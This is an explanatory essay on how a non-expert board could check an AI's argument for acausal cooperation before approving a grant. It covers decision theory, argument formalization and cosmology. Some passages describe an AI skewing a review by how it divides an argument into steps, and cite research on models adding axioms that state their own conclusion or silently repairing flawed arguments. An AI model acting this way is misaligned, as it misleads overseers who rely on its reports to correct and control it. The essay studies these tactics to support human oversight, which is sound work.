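# How Non-Experts Could Check an AI's Arguments for Acausal Cooperation

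## What an acausal proposal asks a principal to accept

Acausal cooperation means acting for the benefit of agents whom one cannot affect or hear from, because one's own choice is evidence that they act likewise. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice, where for decades it mostly concerned puzzles about copies and predictors. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, combined it with the cosmological claim that the universe probably extends far beyond what anyone on Earth can observe or influence. If so, it probably holds many agents who think much as people do, and Oesterheld concluded that people have reason to take those agents' values into account when deciding what to do.

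An AI could reach the same conclusion and propose to spend its principals' money accordingly. A principal is the person or body that the AI acts for and that must approve its proposal. Principals would have to judge an argument about beings nobody can observe, and few of them could have produced that argument themselves.

### Two identical programs

The reasoning starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs below (the row player's is listed first), each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

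| | Other program cooperates | Other program defects |
|---|---|---|
| **This program cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **This program defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) begins with a game between two programs that have identical source code. They run on separate machines and receive the same input. Neither can influence the other, but each knows that the other is a copy of it.

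Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should judge an act only by what it causes. This program's choice has no effect on the other machine, so the program treats its twin's move as fixed, though unknown. If the twin cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating earns 2*q* points on average and defecting earns 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*, which is one point more for every value of *q*. So a program that follows CDT defects, its twin does too, and each gets 1 point.

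Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should judge an act by what it should expect given that it performs the act. Each program should expect its twin to make the same choice it does, so it should expect a payoff of 2 given that it cooperates and 1 given that it defects. Both programs therefore cooperate.

Nobody disputes the arithmetic. A defender of CDT will point out that the twin was going to cooperate anyway, so the cooperating program passed up a third point that was there for the taking. A defender of EDT will reply that this third point was never there, since two identical programs with identical inputs cannot make different choices. (EDT is not the only theory on which twins should cooperate. Treutlein also lists functional decision theory, on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure, and some variants of CDT.)

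Real agents are rarely identical, so suppose that the two choices are linked only with probability *p*. Whether to cooperate then also depends on what the other player does when the link fails. If it does the opposite of whatever this program does, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*p* and defecting 3 − 2*p*, so an EDT agent cooperates only when *p* exceeds three quarters. If an unlinked player always defects, cooperating still yields 2*p* but defecting yields 1, so the agent cooperates when *p* exceeds one half. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave AI models prisoner's dilemmas with a stated similarity score and read the models' reasoning. The models most often assumed that a player who did not match them would defect, but a few assumed it would take the opposite action. An argument of the form "we are 60 percent similar, so we should cooperate"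 can therefore be right or wrong depending on an unstated assumption about what the other player does when the choices are not linked.

### From two programs to a very large universe

A game with more players shows why the size of the universe matters. In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter coined the term "superrationality" for cooperation between agents who reason alike. He also devised a game for twenty people who cannot communicate with each other. In the version Oesterheld uses, each participant can either cooperate, which adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. Each participant gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

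Suppose that when one participant cooperates, the probability that each of the other nineteen cooperates rises by *d*. The expected gain is 19 × $2 × *d*, or $38*d*, and the cost is the $5 forgone. On EDT, cooperation pays when *d* is above about 13 percentage points, which is a strong correlation to expect between strangers. With a million other participants, cooperation pays once *d* passes one in 400,000, so even very weak correlations can be enough if there are enough agents. This is largely why Oesterheld applies the idea to the universe at large and doubts that it matters much for dealings between people on Earth, who are comparatively few and usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide.

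A hypothetical example extends the argument to distant agents. One agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. More work on reducing it would achieve 1 unit of good by her values. The same work spent on a happy society that makes art and does science would achieve 100 units by the values of agents elsewhere who care about such things. Far away, another agent cares about art and interesting things. Her world is already full of them, but it also contains a great deal of suffering that she could relieve with little effort. Neither agent can reach the other. But if they think about such choices in similar ways, generosity by one is evidence of generosity by the other, and each gains more from the other's help than she gives up. Treutlein describes the general situation as a collective prisoner's dilemma between agents who cannot talk or enforce a deal.

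Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, using "multiverse" loosely to include a single, very large universe. It is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), as the *Overview* from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) explains. CLR is a research group that did some of the work on ECL.

In ECL, unlike in an ordinary exchange, the agents a person helps need not be the ones who help her, a point newcomers tend to miss. She might benefit a distant civilization that could never do anything for her, because her choice is evidence that other agents, who can serve her values, act on the same policy. The parties also don't need to inspect one another. "Acausal trade" in the narrower sense usually involves agents who model each other in detail and cooperate on condition that the other does, whereas ECL relies only on the agents' similarity.

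### The argument in five lines, and a case

Stripped down, the argument for ECL runs like this:

1. There are counterparts: distant agents who face a similar choice and reason about it in a similar way.
2. Our choice is evidence about theirs, and evidence of this kind gives us a reason to act.
3. Some counterparts hold values different from ours and care about what happens in our part of the universe.
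4. If we and they all give some weight to one another's values, everyone does better by their own lights than if each pursues only their own.
5. Therefore we should give some weight to their values.

The argument's line about evidence contains two claims. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) can grant that distant decisions correlate with ours and deny that this has any bearing on what to do. The conclusion is also much weaker than any actual proposal. "Some weight" could mean a tenth of a budget or a thousandth. To turn that conclusion into a proposal, someone has to work out the terms of a compromise with parties who never meet, which Treutlein treats as a bargaining problem.

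Suppose a foundation has $100 million and exists to reduce suffering. An AI manages its grants, subject to approval by a board whose members know about medicine, accounting and charity law but have never studied decision theory or cosmology. The AI proposes spending $10 million on restoring wild landscapes and on basic science, neither of which the board values for its own sake. It explains that the foundation's usual programs have run into diminishing returns, then gives the five-line argument.

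The AI claims that the board's own goal will be better met overall if the board approves the grant, which is bolder than asking for charity toward aliens. Spending $10 million less on relieving suffering here is supposed to go along with more relief of suffering elsewhere, in places from which the foundation will never receive a report. Board members who are fond of wilderness may want to approve the grant anyway, but that is a different reason, and they should say so.

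Oesterheld preferred AIs that would work out acausal cooperation for themselves to AIs with the compromise values built in. An AI that works it out for itself can correct its designers' mistakes about the compromise, and can stop putting resources into it if it discovers that the other agents don't exist. He also noted that if the theory fails altogether, an AI built to care directly about extraterrestrial values is much worse than one that simply holds ours. The foundation's board takes a small version of that risk each time it approves such a grant.

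There is some evidence that AI models are receptive to the reasoning behind such proposals, which bears on how likely an AI is to make one. Kundu and colleagues found that six of the nine models they tested always defected when the stated similarity was zero and always cooperated when it was 100 percent. They also cite evaluations by the AI company Anthropic in which more capable models tended to favor EDT more. Kundu and colleagues' tests were short games against a described opponent, with ten samples per setting, and are very different from a grant proposal about distant civilizations.

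The same experiments give a board reason not to treat its AI's opinion as a finding, since a different AI might give the opposite advice on the same facts. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often, 70 percent of the time, at a stated similarity of 80 percent, then stopped cooperating altogether as similarity rose further. Neither theory easily explains that pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash even responded to similarity scores that were random noise.

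### Why the usual checks fail

Boards often approve proposals they don't fully understand. They rely on the results of a pilot, an outside expert's opinion, or the adviser's record, but all three work badly for acausal proposals.

A pilot would have nothing to measure, because no result will ever come back from the counterparts. Oesterheld points out that superrationality would remain untestable even if the other player sat in the next room. Suppose someone cooperates with an exact copy of herself and collects the money. A causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated either way, so she would have earned more by defecting. Observing the outcome can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what would have happened if she had defected.

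An outside opinion depends heavily on whom the board asks. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or take a small prize as well. A reliable predictor has put a larger prize in the box only if it foresaw that the player would leave the small one. CDT recommends taking both, and EDT recommends taking only the closed box. Oesterheld, who favors taking only the box, reports a survey of professional philosophers, published in 2014, in which about 30 percent favored taking both and about 20 percent favored taking only the box. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favor taking both. Rejecting CDT doesn't settle the matter either. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) suspects that agents correlate far more with those who share their values than with those who don't, which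 would remove much of the point of a compromise. CLR does not currently count ECL among its research priorities, though there could be many reasons for that.

The board cannot safely rely on its own first reaction either. When Hofstadter tried his game on twenty friends and colleagues, fourteen defected, and some of the six who cooperated had reasons unrelated to superrationality. One had flipped a coin, and another didn't want a journal to record him as a defector. Clever people can miss this argument at first, and the fact that they miss it is little evidence about whether it is sound.

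That leaves the AI's record, which an AI can build up on part of the subject. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a benchmark called DTBench with 537 multiple-choice questions about decisions that are informative about the behavior of similar agents. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers. The other 130 concern attitudes, such as whether one should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and don't count toward the score because they have no correct answer. A perfect score would show that a model can work out what EDT implies, but not that anyone should follow EDT, and the foundation's decision about its $10 million depends on both. If the AI does reason better than the board, the board's failure to find a flaw is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

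*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) defines a conceptual question as one with no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for resolving it, on which people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Whether evidence without causation gives a reason to act is entirely conceptual. The five lines also raise questions that are not purely conceptual. The size of the universe is at least partly a matter for physics, and the gains from a compromise can be calculated once someone has stated its terms.

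They also claim, more hopefully, that people can often judge an argument when they can't judge its conclusion. For example, nobody can say for certain whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but if someone defends it only for finite worlds, anyone who has followed the exchange can see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness doesn't apply. Similarly, a board might judge whether a particular argument for ECL holds up while leaving open whether ECL is correct.

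### Two ways for a review to go wrong

An argument is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and its premises are true. Reviewers make a false acceptance when they approve an unsound argument, and a false rejection when they turn down a sound one. An argument is *checkable*, for a given group of reviewers using a given procedure, to the extent that both errors are rare. Checkability depends on the reviewers, since a proof that any mathematician could check in an hour may be uncheckable for the board of a foundation. Both errors count because a board could avoid every false acceptance by refusing every argument without checking any.

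Error rates that sound tolerable can still produce bad decisions, and when most of the arguments that reach a board are unsound, the rate of false acceptance matters most. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five arguments is sound, and that reviewers misjudge 20 percent of the sound arguments and 20 percent of the unsound ones. Out of 100 arguments, they will approve 16 of the 20 sound ones and 16 of the 80 unsound ones, so half their approvals will be mistakes. If they instead accept only 5 percent of the unsound arguments and nothing else changes, they will approve 4 unsound arguments, and four in five approvals will be correct.

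The losses from the two possible errors are hard to compare. If the board wrongly accepts, it loses up to $10 million of work on suffering, a figure given in the proposal. If it wrongly refuses, it loses whatever the compromise would have been worth, and the only estimate of that comes from the argument under review. An AI might say that the stakes are astronomical and that refusal is therefore reckless. But a board that accepts this estimate without checking it has already accepted the argument's claims about the counterparts and the correlation, and most of its claims about the bargain.

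The board can also reject an unsound argument without denying its conclusion. ECL might be correct while the AI's argument for it is unsound. The board would then be right to send the argument back, and the AI could return with a better one.

No published procedure appears to exist for non-experts to check an AI's case for acausal cooperation. Philosophers and a few AI researchers have studied ECL itself, and others have rated arguments on conceptual questions. Researchers in scalable oversight study how people can supervise AIs that know more than they do, for instance by having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. The error rates of these oversight methods on arguments for ECL are not available, because counting false acceptances requires knowing which arguments are sound. Reviewers would have to measure error rates on arguments whose flaws are known in advance, then judge how far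 those rates carry over to ECL.

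## Writing the argument out so that each step can be checked

Suppose the AI's case for the grant reaches the board as a paragraph:

> The universe almost certainly contains many agents who reason much as we do. Being generous toward what they value makes them more likely to be generous toward what we value. Our usual programs have run into diminishing returns, so we give up little. Spending $10 million on wild landscapes and basic science will therefore do more for our mission than spending it as we normally would.

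The paragraph reads well, but a board could discuss it for an afternoon without finding out which claim its members disagree about. Writing the argument out means giving each claim a numbered line, then checking at every "therefore" whether the lines before it could all be true and the next one false. If they could, a premise is missing, and someone has to write it down. This method breaks the paragraph into about ten steps.

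| Step | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| 1. A great many agents exist whom the foundation can never affect or hear from. | Observation |
| 2. Many of them are counterparts: they face a similar choice and reason about it in a similar way. | Observation |
| 3. Some counterparts value wild landscapes or science wherever these exist, and some whose aims differ from the board's could relieve suffering cheaply. | Observation |
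| 4. The board's approval would be evidence that counterparts make similar concessions. | Philosophical argument |
| 5. It would be evidence about counterparts whose values differ from the board's, and not only about those who share them. | Philosophical argument |
| 6. What counterparts do, given approval, counts for the board as much as something the grant causes. | Philosophical argument |
| 7. A reasonable compromise would ask about $10 million of a foundation in this position. | Calculation |
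| 8. So, given approval, the board should expect more extra relief of suffering elsewhere than $10 million would buy here (from 1–5 and 7). | Calculation |
| 9. The board cares about suffering equally wherever it occurs. | The board's own values |
| 10. So the grant serves the board's aim better than another $10 million of its usual programs (from 6, 8 and 9). | Calculation |

Step 10 is narrower than "approve the grant". A smaller grant might do better still, and charity law might forbid this one, but the board can handle those questions as it would for any other proposal.

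The board can use the right-hand column to see whom to ask about each step. Nobody will ever observe a counterpart, but evidence from astronomy and biology bears on whether any exist, and the board can consult experts in those fields. "Calculation" here includes logic, because anyone competent who starts from the same inputs should get the same answer. The steps marked "philosophical argument" are conceptual questions, so the board can hear the arguments but can't look up the result. The board alone should decide step 9. If its members think the foundation exists for people on Earth, the AI has no expertise that could correct them.

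A step that seems to need two labels is usually two steps. Step 7 is really a choice of rule for dividing the gains, which is philosophical, followed by arithmetic. (Step 4 is mixed too, since how alike the agents are is a matter of fact and which likenesses count is not.)

The wording of step 6 leaves out EDT because other theories could also support the step. A board that rejects EDT therefore still has to decide whether to accept step 6.

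### What a proof assistant can certify

An argument is valid if its conclusion can't be false while its premises are all true. "All foundations are on the Moon; this is a foundation; so it is on the Moon" is valid. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises.

A proof assistant is a program that checks every line of a formal proof against fixed rules. Once someone has put steps 6, 8 and 9 into its language, it can certify that step 10 follows from them. Related programs called theorem provers search for proofs, while model finders search for a possible situation in which all the premises hold, which would show that the premises don't contradict one another. None of these programs can check whether any counterparts exist.

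The best-known use of such tools on a philosophical argument concerns the logician Kurt Gödel's proof of the existence of God. Gödel showed a sketch of it to his colleague Dana Scott in 1970, and Scott then presented a slightly modified form. The proof leaves one term undefined, a "positive" property. Its axioms include that exactly one of any property and its negation is positive, that whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive, and that necessary existence is positive. The conclusion is that a Godlike being, defined as one with every positive property, necessarily exists.

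Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, checked Scott's version of Gödel's proof with several theorem provers and two proof assistants. They found that its axioms were consistent and that its theorems followed from them. The proof needed only a logic of necessity weaker than the standard system S5. When they left out one short clause, which is in Scott's version but not in Gödel's 1970 manuscript, the axioms became inconsistent.

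The clause belongs to the definition of an "essence". Gödel called a property an essence of a thing if it necessarily implies every property that the thing has. He did not require the thing to have the essence itself. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, trace what goes wrong:

- Nothing can be different from itself, so the property of being different from itself implies every property, trivially. By Gödel's definition it is therefore an essence of everything.
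- A thing exists necessarily, in Gödel's sense, if something must have each of its essences. Nothing can have this one, so nothing can exist necessarily.
- Necessary existence is then also an impossible property and implies every other, including being different from itself. Since necessary existence is positive, being different from itself is positive too.
- But being different from itself also implies being identical to itself, which must then be positive as well. A property and its negation are now both positive, which the axioms rule out.

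Anything follows from contradictory premises, so Gödel's version "proves" both its conclusion and the opposite. Scott had added the missing clause because it seemed natural, unaware that it prevented a contradiction. Philosophers had discussed the argument since the early 1970s, but Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo write in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody noticed the problem until the theorem prover LEO-II found it in 2013. Benzmüller and Scott later acknowledged that the philosopher R. M. Adams had apparently seen it, though he never used the word "inconsistency". Understanding LEO-II's refutation took a long time, so a board may struggle to read such output directly.

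Neither result settles whether God exists. The contradiction shows that one set of axioms can't all be true, which doesn't make the conclusion false. The verified version establishes the conclusion only if its axioms are true, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo left the discussion of those to people. The computer helped with that discussion by deriving further consequences. Benzmüller and Scott report that the repaired axioms also imply "modal collapse", the doctrine that whatever is true is necessarily true, so nothing about the world could have been different. Gödel may have welcomed this. Someone who finds it absurd has a reason to reject an axiom, even without knowing which.

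A board could use the same trick on the ten steps, because none of them depends on landscapes being a nice thing to pay for. If enough counterparts valued something the board finds repugnant, the same reasoning would support paying for that, and the board should ask the AI whether it accepts this consequence.

### The translation gap

A proof assistant checks the formal statements it receives, which may not mean what the original sentences meant. In Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, translated 303 short logic problems from English and tried to prove or refute the conclusions. A model that did both jobs in one pass usually reported failure when it couldn't find a proof, and the tests found no systematic cheating. When the experimenters held the translation fixed before asking for a proof, GPT-5 sometimes added new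 axioms, and 59 of the 105 they analyzed stated the conclusion itself.

Comparing the two stages exposes that kind of problem, but not a bad translation in the first stage, which was where DeepSeek-R1 tended to go wrong. In one case from the single-pass tests, the model translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the AI judge that was supposed to catch such errors missed it.

Translators can also repair a bad argument without mentioning it. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, call this silent correction. They took steps from worked mathematics problems, made them false, and counted how often the formal version was still provable. One system changed a variable from a real number to a whole number. No whole number satisfied the premises, so the false claim followed trivially. Models specially trained for translation often produced provable versions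 of false steps, and general-purpose models did so much less.

This sort of repair is useful in some settings. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), for example, describes a method that judges a translation partly by whether it makes the whole argument valid. That method suits a charitable reading of a philosopher's work, but it is a poor way to vet a request for $10 million. The board could instead use Cornish and colleagues' test, which is to reverse step 5 in the English text, have the AI formalize the text again, and check whether step 8 is still proved. If it is, something is wrong with the translation.

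Having a second AI compare the two versions is of limited help, because current models often miss errors. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of eight models on 460 pairs of mathematical statements and formal translations. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them at locating errors, found every error in only 34.3 percent of the faulty translations. In a companion test, the models had to work without the surrounding definitions, which made some translations impossible to judge. Astra recognized this in 28.2 percent of those cases. Arguments for acausal cooperation are probably harder to compare, because they rely on phrases like "a reasonable compromise" between civilizations, which have no textbook definition as mathematical symbols do.

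The choice of logic is a further premise that is easy to overlook. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, warn that proof assistants can build in assumptions that users never see. (Some libraries define one divided by zero as zero because it simplifies proofs.) For the foundation, the main risk is in translating the word "if". In standard logic, "if the board approves, counterparts will cooperate" is true whenever the board doesn't approve, whatever the counterparts do. The standard "if" also doesn't distinguish between approval causing cooperation and approval being evidence of it, which is what defenders of CDT and EDT disagree about. A translator who uses it therefore leaves the main dispute out of the version that gets checked.

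*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes a workable way to divide the checking. A person confirms that the formal premises and conclusion match the original ones, and the proof assistant checks every step between them. The board would then compare ten lines, with help from someone who reads the notation, and could ignore the proof itself.

### Letting an AI write the argument out

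Most boards will want a machine to produce the numbered version too. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine for this called GAAR (Generalized Automatic Argument Reconstruction). A language model first looks for fallacies, then lists the premises, including unstated ones, and translates them into logical formulas. A solver checks whether the conclusion follows and deletes premises that no proof uses. The model translates what remains back into English, and a judge model checks whether the result is accurate, complete and free of padding. If not, the engine tries again.

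One example is a debating argument that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, which also prevents the development of a potential human being. GAAR's first attempt was valid, but the judge rejected it because one of the supplied premises was so general that it also covered celibacy. The second attempt replaced that premise with one about only contraception and abortion, and it passed.

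GAAR's reconstructions were all valid, partly because its engine sends invalid ones back for another try. The best result from simply prompting a model was 80.8 percent, from GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. On faithfulness to the original text, GAAR was barely ahead of GPT-5.2, which won 48.8 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged these comparisons and was also the model inside the engine, but a human expert who checked a sample agreed with about 89 percent of its verdicts. The expert also found 207 of 209 translations into logic correct. That is a far better result than Feng and colleagues reported, but the task was easier because GAAR translates premises it has already tidied up, using symbols it defines itself.

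Ryu and colleagues then ran GAAR on 3,175 arguments to make a dataset, Arguinas. Small models that trained on it before training on a particular task did better on most of seven tests of critical thinking. The arguments in the dataset averaged about 270 words and eight premises. About 41 percent of the premises were unstated, so reviewers who check only what an AI has written down may be skipping a large part of its case.

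The Arguinas arguments come from debating handbooks, newspaper and reference sites, and AI models writing on debate topics. Readers with ordinary general knowledge can often tell when a premise about school uniforms or carbon taxes is missing, but few could tell when one about decision correlation is missing. There appears to be no published test of GAAR on acausal arguments. The ten steps also depend on amounts and probabilities, which GAAR's formulas don't naturally express.

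A deeper problem is that adding a premise can make any argument valid. GAAR handles arguments that aren't strictly deductive by adding a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". For the AI's paragraph, the added premise would be "If many agents reason as we do and generosity costs us little, then the grant will do more for our mission." The solver would accept the resulting argument as valid, even though this one premise would replace nearly everything in steps 4 to 8.

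### Faults to look for in the numbered version

Step 5 is a premise that is missing from the AI's paragraph, and DiGiovanni's suspicion about correlation casts doubt on it. If the board's choice is evidence only about agents who share its values, approval suggests that other opponents of suffering are also giving their money away and that nobody is helping in return. Even short arguments can have such gaps. *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (2020), which formalizes arguments from the debate over climate engineering, begins with the claim that deployment is undesirable because it is morally wrong. That inference needs an unstated premise linking moral wrongness to undesirability.

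**A word that changes meaning between steps.** The AI wrote that generosity will "make it more likely" that others are generous. Most readers will take this as a causal claim, which is false. It may be true as a claim about evidence, but then the argument needs step 6. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, put the word "influence" in quotation marks when they describe this evidential relation, and an AI's summary can easily drop them. To catch such shifts, the board can have someone define each important word once and substitute the definition wherever the word occurs. "Similar" should also be defined, since two agents can be similar in being good at logic without being similar enough for one's choice to be strong evidence about the other's.

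Step 8 is the worst example of a step too large to judge. It combines the number of counterparts, how much the board's approval should raise its estimate that each will make a concession, how much suffering each concession would relieve, and what $10 million achieves at home. The foundation's records bear only on the last. A step is small enough when a reviewer could say what would make it false. Researchers can test whether non-experts judge such steps well.

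An AI that wants the board's approval could skew the review by choosing how to divide the argument into steps. It could devote six steps to the size of the universe, where the evidence is fairly good, and only one to everything about correlation. The board would then see nine out of ten steps pass. The number of steps also affects the result if the board later multiplies their probabilities.

The writer can also choose the vocabulary. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) shows that "every student passed some exam" has several acceptable formal versions, one of which treats "passed some exam" as a single indivisible property. That version gives no way to ask which exam a student passed. Similarly, if the AI's formal language has one property called "cooperates", the board can't ask how much a counterpart gives or whose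 values it serves, and steps 5 and 7 can't be stated.

The board can protect itself by having someone else, or a different AI, write out the same paragraph without seeing the first version. Lines that appear in only one version are a good place to start asking questions. The AI that made the proposal should then confirm that the merged version is its argument, so that it can't answer an objection by saying it meant something else.

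## Checking that the counterparts exist

The first three of the ten steps are claims about what exists. Step 1 combines two claims, since a universe can be enormous and nearly empty, so the board has four things to check: that the universe is much larger than the part we can observe, that it contains many civilizations, that some of their members reason about this kind of choice the way the board does, and that some of those members hold different values that we can estimate. Independent experts can help a great deal with the first claim but hardly at all with the last.

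### How far space extends

We can see only as far as light has had time to travel, which is now about 46 billion light-years in every direction. This is only the limit of our view, so cosmologists expect more of the universe beyond it. How much more depends partly on the curvature of space. "Closed" space curves back on itself like the surface of a ball and is finite. "Flat" and "open" space are infinite in their simplest forms. Astronomers measure curvature by comparing the known sizes of distant features with how large they appear, both in galaxy surveys and in the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can see.

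Current measurements suggest that space is close to flat, with a slight lean toward open. On the usual scale, zero is flat and positive numbers are open. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which combines a large galaxy survey with the microwave background, gives 0.0021 with a standard error of 0.0011, and the DESI team regards this as consistent with flatness. Similar combinations in *SPT-3G D1* (2025) lie between 2.0 and 3.0 standard errors from flat. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (Turner, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the microwave background and gives values from 0.22 to 0.33, but the errors are about a hundred times wider, so flat space is again only about two standard errors away. Earlier, data from the Planck satellite, taken alone, favored a closed universe by more than three standard errors (*Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies*, 2026). If the board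 consults a cosmologist, it will probably hear that space is flat as far as anyone can tell.

No measurement can show that the curvature is exactly zero, and how probable flatness seems depends on what one assumes before looking at the data. In *Applications of Bayesian model averaging to the curvature and size*, Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2011) used the data of the time to calculate the probability that the universe is flat. They got 98.6 percent when they first assumed that, among curved universes, all amounts of curvature were equally likely, but 46.2 percent when they assumed instead that all orders of magnitude were equally likely.

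Exact flatness wouldn't make space infinite either. *The Topology of the Universe* (Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026) calls that inference a long-standing misconception. Flat space can have 18 overall shapes, some of them finite. In the simplest finite one, a traveler who goes far enough in a straight line arrives back where she started. If space were small enough, we would see the same circle of the microwave background in two different directions. Searches have found no such circles, so the shortest way around the universe from here is at least about 98.5 percent of the diameter of the sphere from which the microwave background reaches us.

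A cube-shaped universe of this kind could pass that test with only about twice the volume we can see. The limit is stronger if space is a three-dimensional sphere. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) then puts the radius of curvature above 343 billion light-years, with 95 percent confidence. By the formula that Vardanyan and colleagues use, such a universe has at least about 1,900 times the volume of the observable part.

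The case for anything much bigger than that comes from theory. Inflation is a hypothetical burst of accelerating expansion in the first instant of the universe. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) lists many problems with inflation but still calls it the dominant account of that period. Inflation should have stretched space so much that any remaining curvature is too small to measure. For the universe to be only slightly larger than what we see, inflation would have had to stop at just the right moment. Copi and colleagues grant that this looks like a coincidence, but they don't think that rules out a universe of that size.

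In many models, inflation also never stops everywhere at once. This "eternal" inflation keeps producing new regions, each in effect its own universe. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (Azhar and Butterfield, 2016) notes that inflation has become widely accepted, but calls eternal inflation very speculative because nobody knows the physics of such an early period.

The physicist Max Tegmark sorts possible multiverses into four levels, and Oesterheld draws on all of them in substance. Level I is more space like ours, too far away for us to observe. Level II is the other regions that eternal inflation would produce, possibly with different physical constants. Level III is the branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which between 10 and 50 percent of physicists supported in the tentative polls that Oesterheld cites. Level IV is every mathematically possible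 universe. The AI shouldn't need the higher levels, and Level IV would undermine its case. Oesterheld points out that if everything possible happens somewhere whatever we do, no action seems better than any other.

### How many civilizations there are

Suppose the universe is 1,900 times the size of the part we can see. It contains roughly 1,900 civilizations if they arise about once per region the size of the visible part, but we are almost certainly alone if they arise once per million such regions.

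Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Astronomers usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying factors such as the number of stars, the fraction with suitable planets, and the fraction of those planets on which life begins. They have good values for the early factors from telescope observations. But we have only one planet from which to estimate the chances that life begins and then becomes intelligent, and it isn't a random sample, because we would find ourselves on an inhabited planet however rare such planets were. Oesterheld relies on the size of the universe and doesn't estimate how often life arises. An honest biologist will give the board a range of many orders of magnitude. Finding an independent origin of life on Mars, for example, would narrow that range a great deal.

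An infinite universe would remove the difficulty if matter everywhere is arranged much as it is here, because any nonzero chance of civilization would then yield infinitely many civilizations. But that assumption extrapolates from the part of the universe we can observe. Azhar and Butterfield review theorems by the philosopher John Manchak about an observer who knows the complete geometry of every place from which a signal could have reached her. She still can't work out the overall structure of her universe, because almost every universe that general relativity allows has a partner that would look the same to her but differs elsewhere. Standard cosmology relies on the universe looking the same in all directions, which may not be true of the partner. Manchak builds these partners by cutting and pasting pieces of spacetime, which looks unphysical, and cosmologists have mostly ignored the result.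 It matters more for step 1, which is entirely about places from which no signal has reached us.

The AI may reply that the board should act as if the counterparts exist even at a probability of 50 percent, because the board's choice matters far more if they do. Oesterheld makes the same argument, but it is about the stakes and gives no evidence that the counterparts exist. It also depends on what one values. Oesterheld notes that someone who cares about average welfare across the universe has the most influence if the universe is small, and should arguably act as if it is.

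### Whether they think as the board does, and what they want

In an infinite universe of that kind, somebody somewhere reasons just as the board does. The harder question is who else reasons that way, and everything we know about it comes from one species. (Whether agents who reason alike also decide alike is a further question, which belongs to step 4.)

Oesterheld's examples of people who might accept this kind of reasoning include members of the online forum LessWrong. In the forum's surveys, people who would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem outnumbered those who would take both by about ten to one. They were also overwhelmingly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. He doubts that they are typical, because early adopters of an odd idea often differ from the people who take it up later, and because most agents who reason this way might be AIs or computer emulations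 of brains rather than evolved creatures.

He proposes two ways to find out what distant agents value. The first is to study human values, especially those about faraway things, because agents elsewhere will mostly affect places far from us, and we will mostly affect places far from them. Psychologists have found that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in space, time or social relationship, so people's attitudes to the far future may indicate their attitudes to other civilizations. In one group of studies, participants imagined how changes such as legalizing marijuana or acting on climate change would affect society in 2050. They tended to support a change if they thought it would make people more caring and moral. Expected effects on technology, the economy or crime mattered less.

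The second way is to study what shapes values, such as biological and cultural evolution, and ask which human values those processes would also produce elsewhere. For example, evolved creatures that live in groups probably have some concern for others who can return a favor, but they are unlikely to care about the United States.

Psychologists can repeat the studies about 2050, but nobody can test whether the results extend from the participants to people in general, then to people who accept acausal reasoning, and then to evolved aliens and whatever machines the aliens have built. Oesterheld says that such surveys provide "only … very weak evidence" about what a compromise should contain, and that many people have told him in private that we should stick to our own values for this reason.

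Oesterheld answers that one can help without knowing much, by promoting things that a wide range of agents would want. Most value systems agree, for example, that war and premature death are bad. The board would therefore do well to ask its AI why a wide range of agents would want wild landscapes. Basic science has some support, since Oesterheld expects agents who take up an idea as abstract as acausal cooperation to care about knowledge. The case for landscapes is weaker, because evolved creatures may well like the sort of place they evolved in, but that place needn't resemble a forest on Earth.

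### Shares of an infinite population

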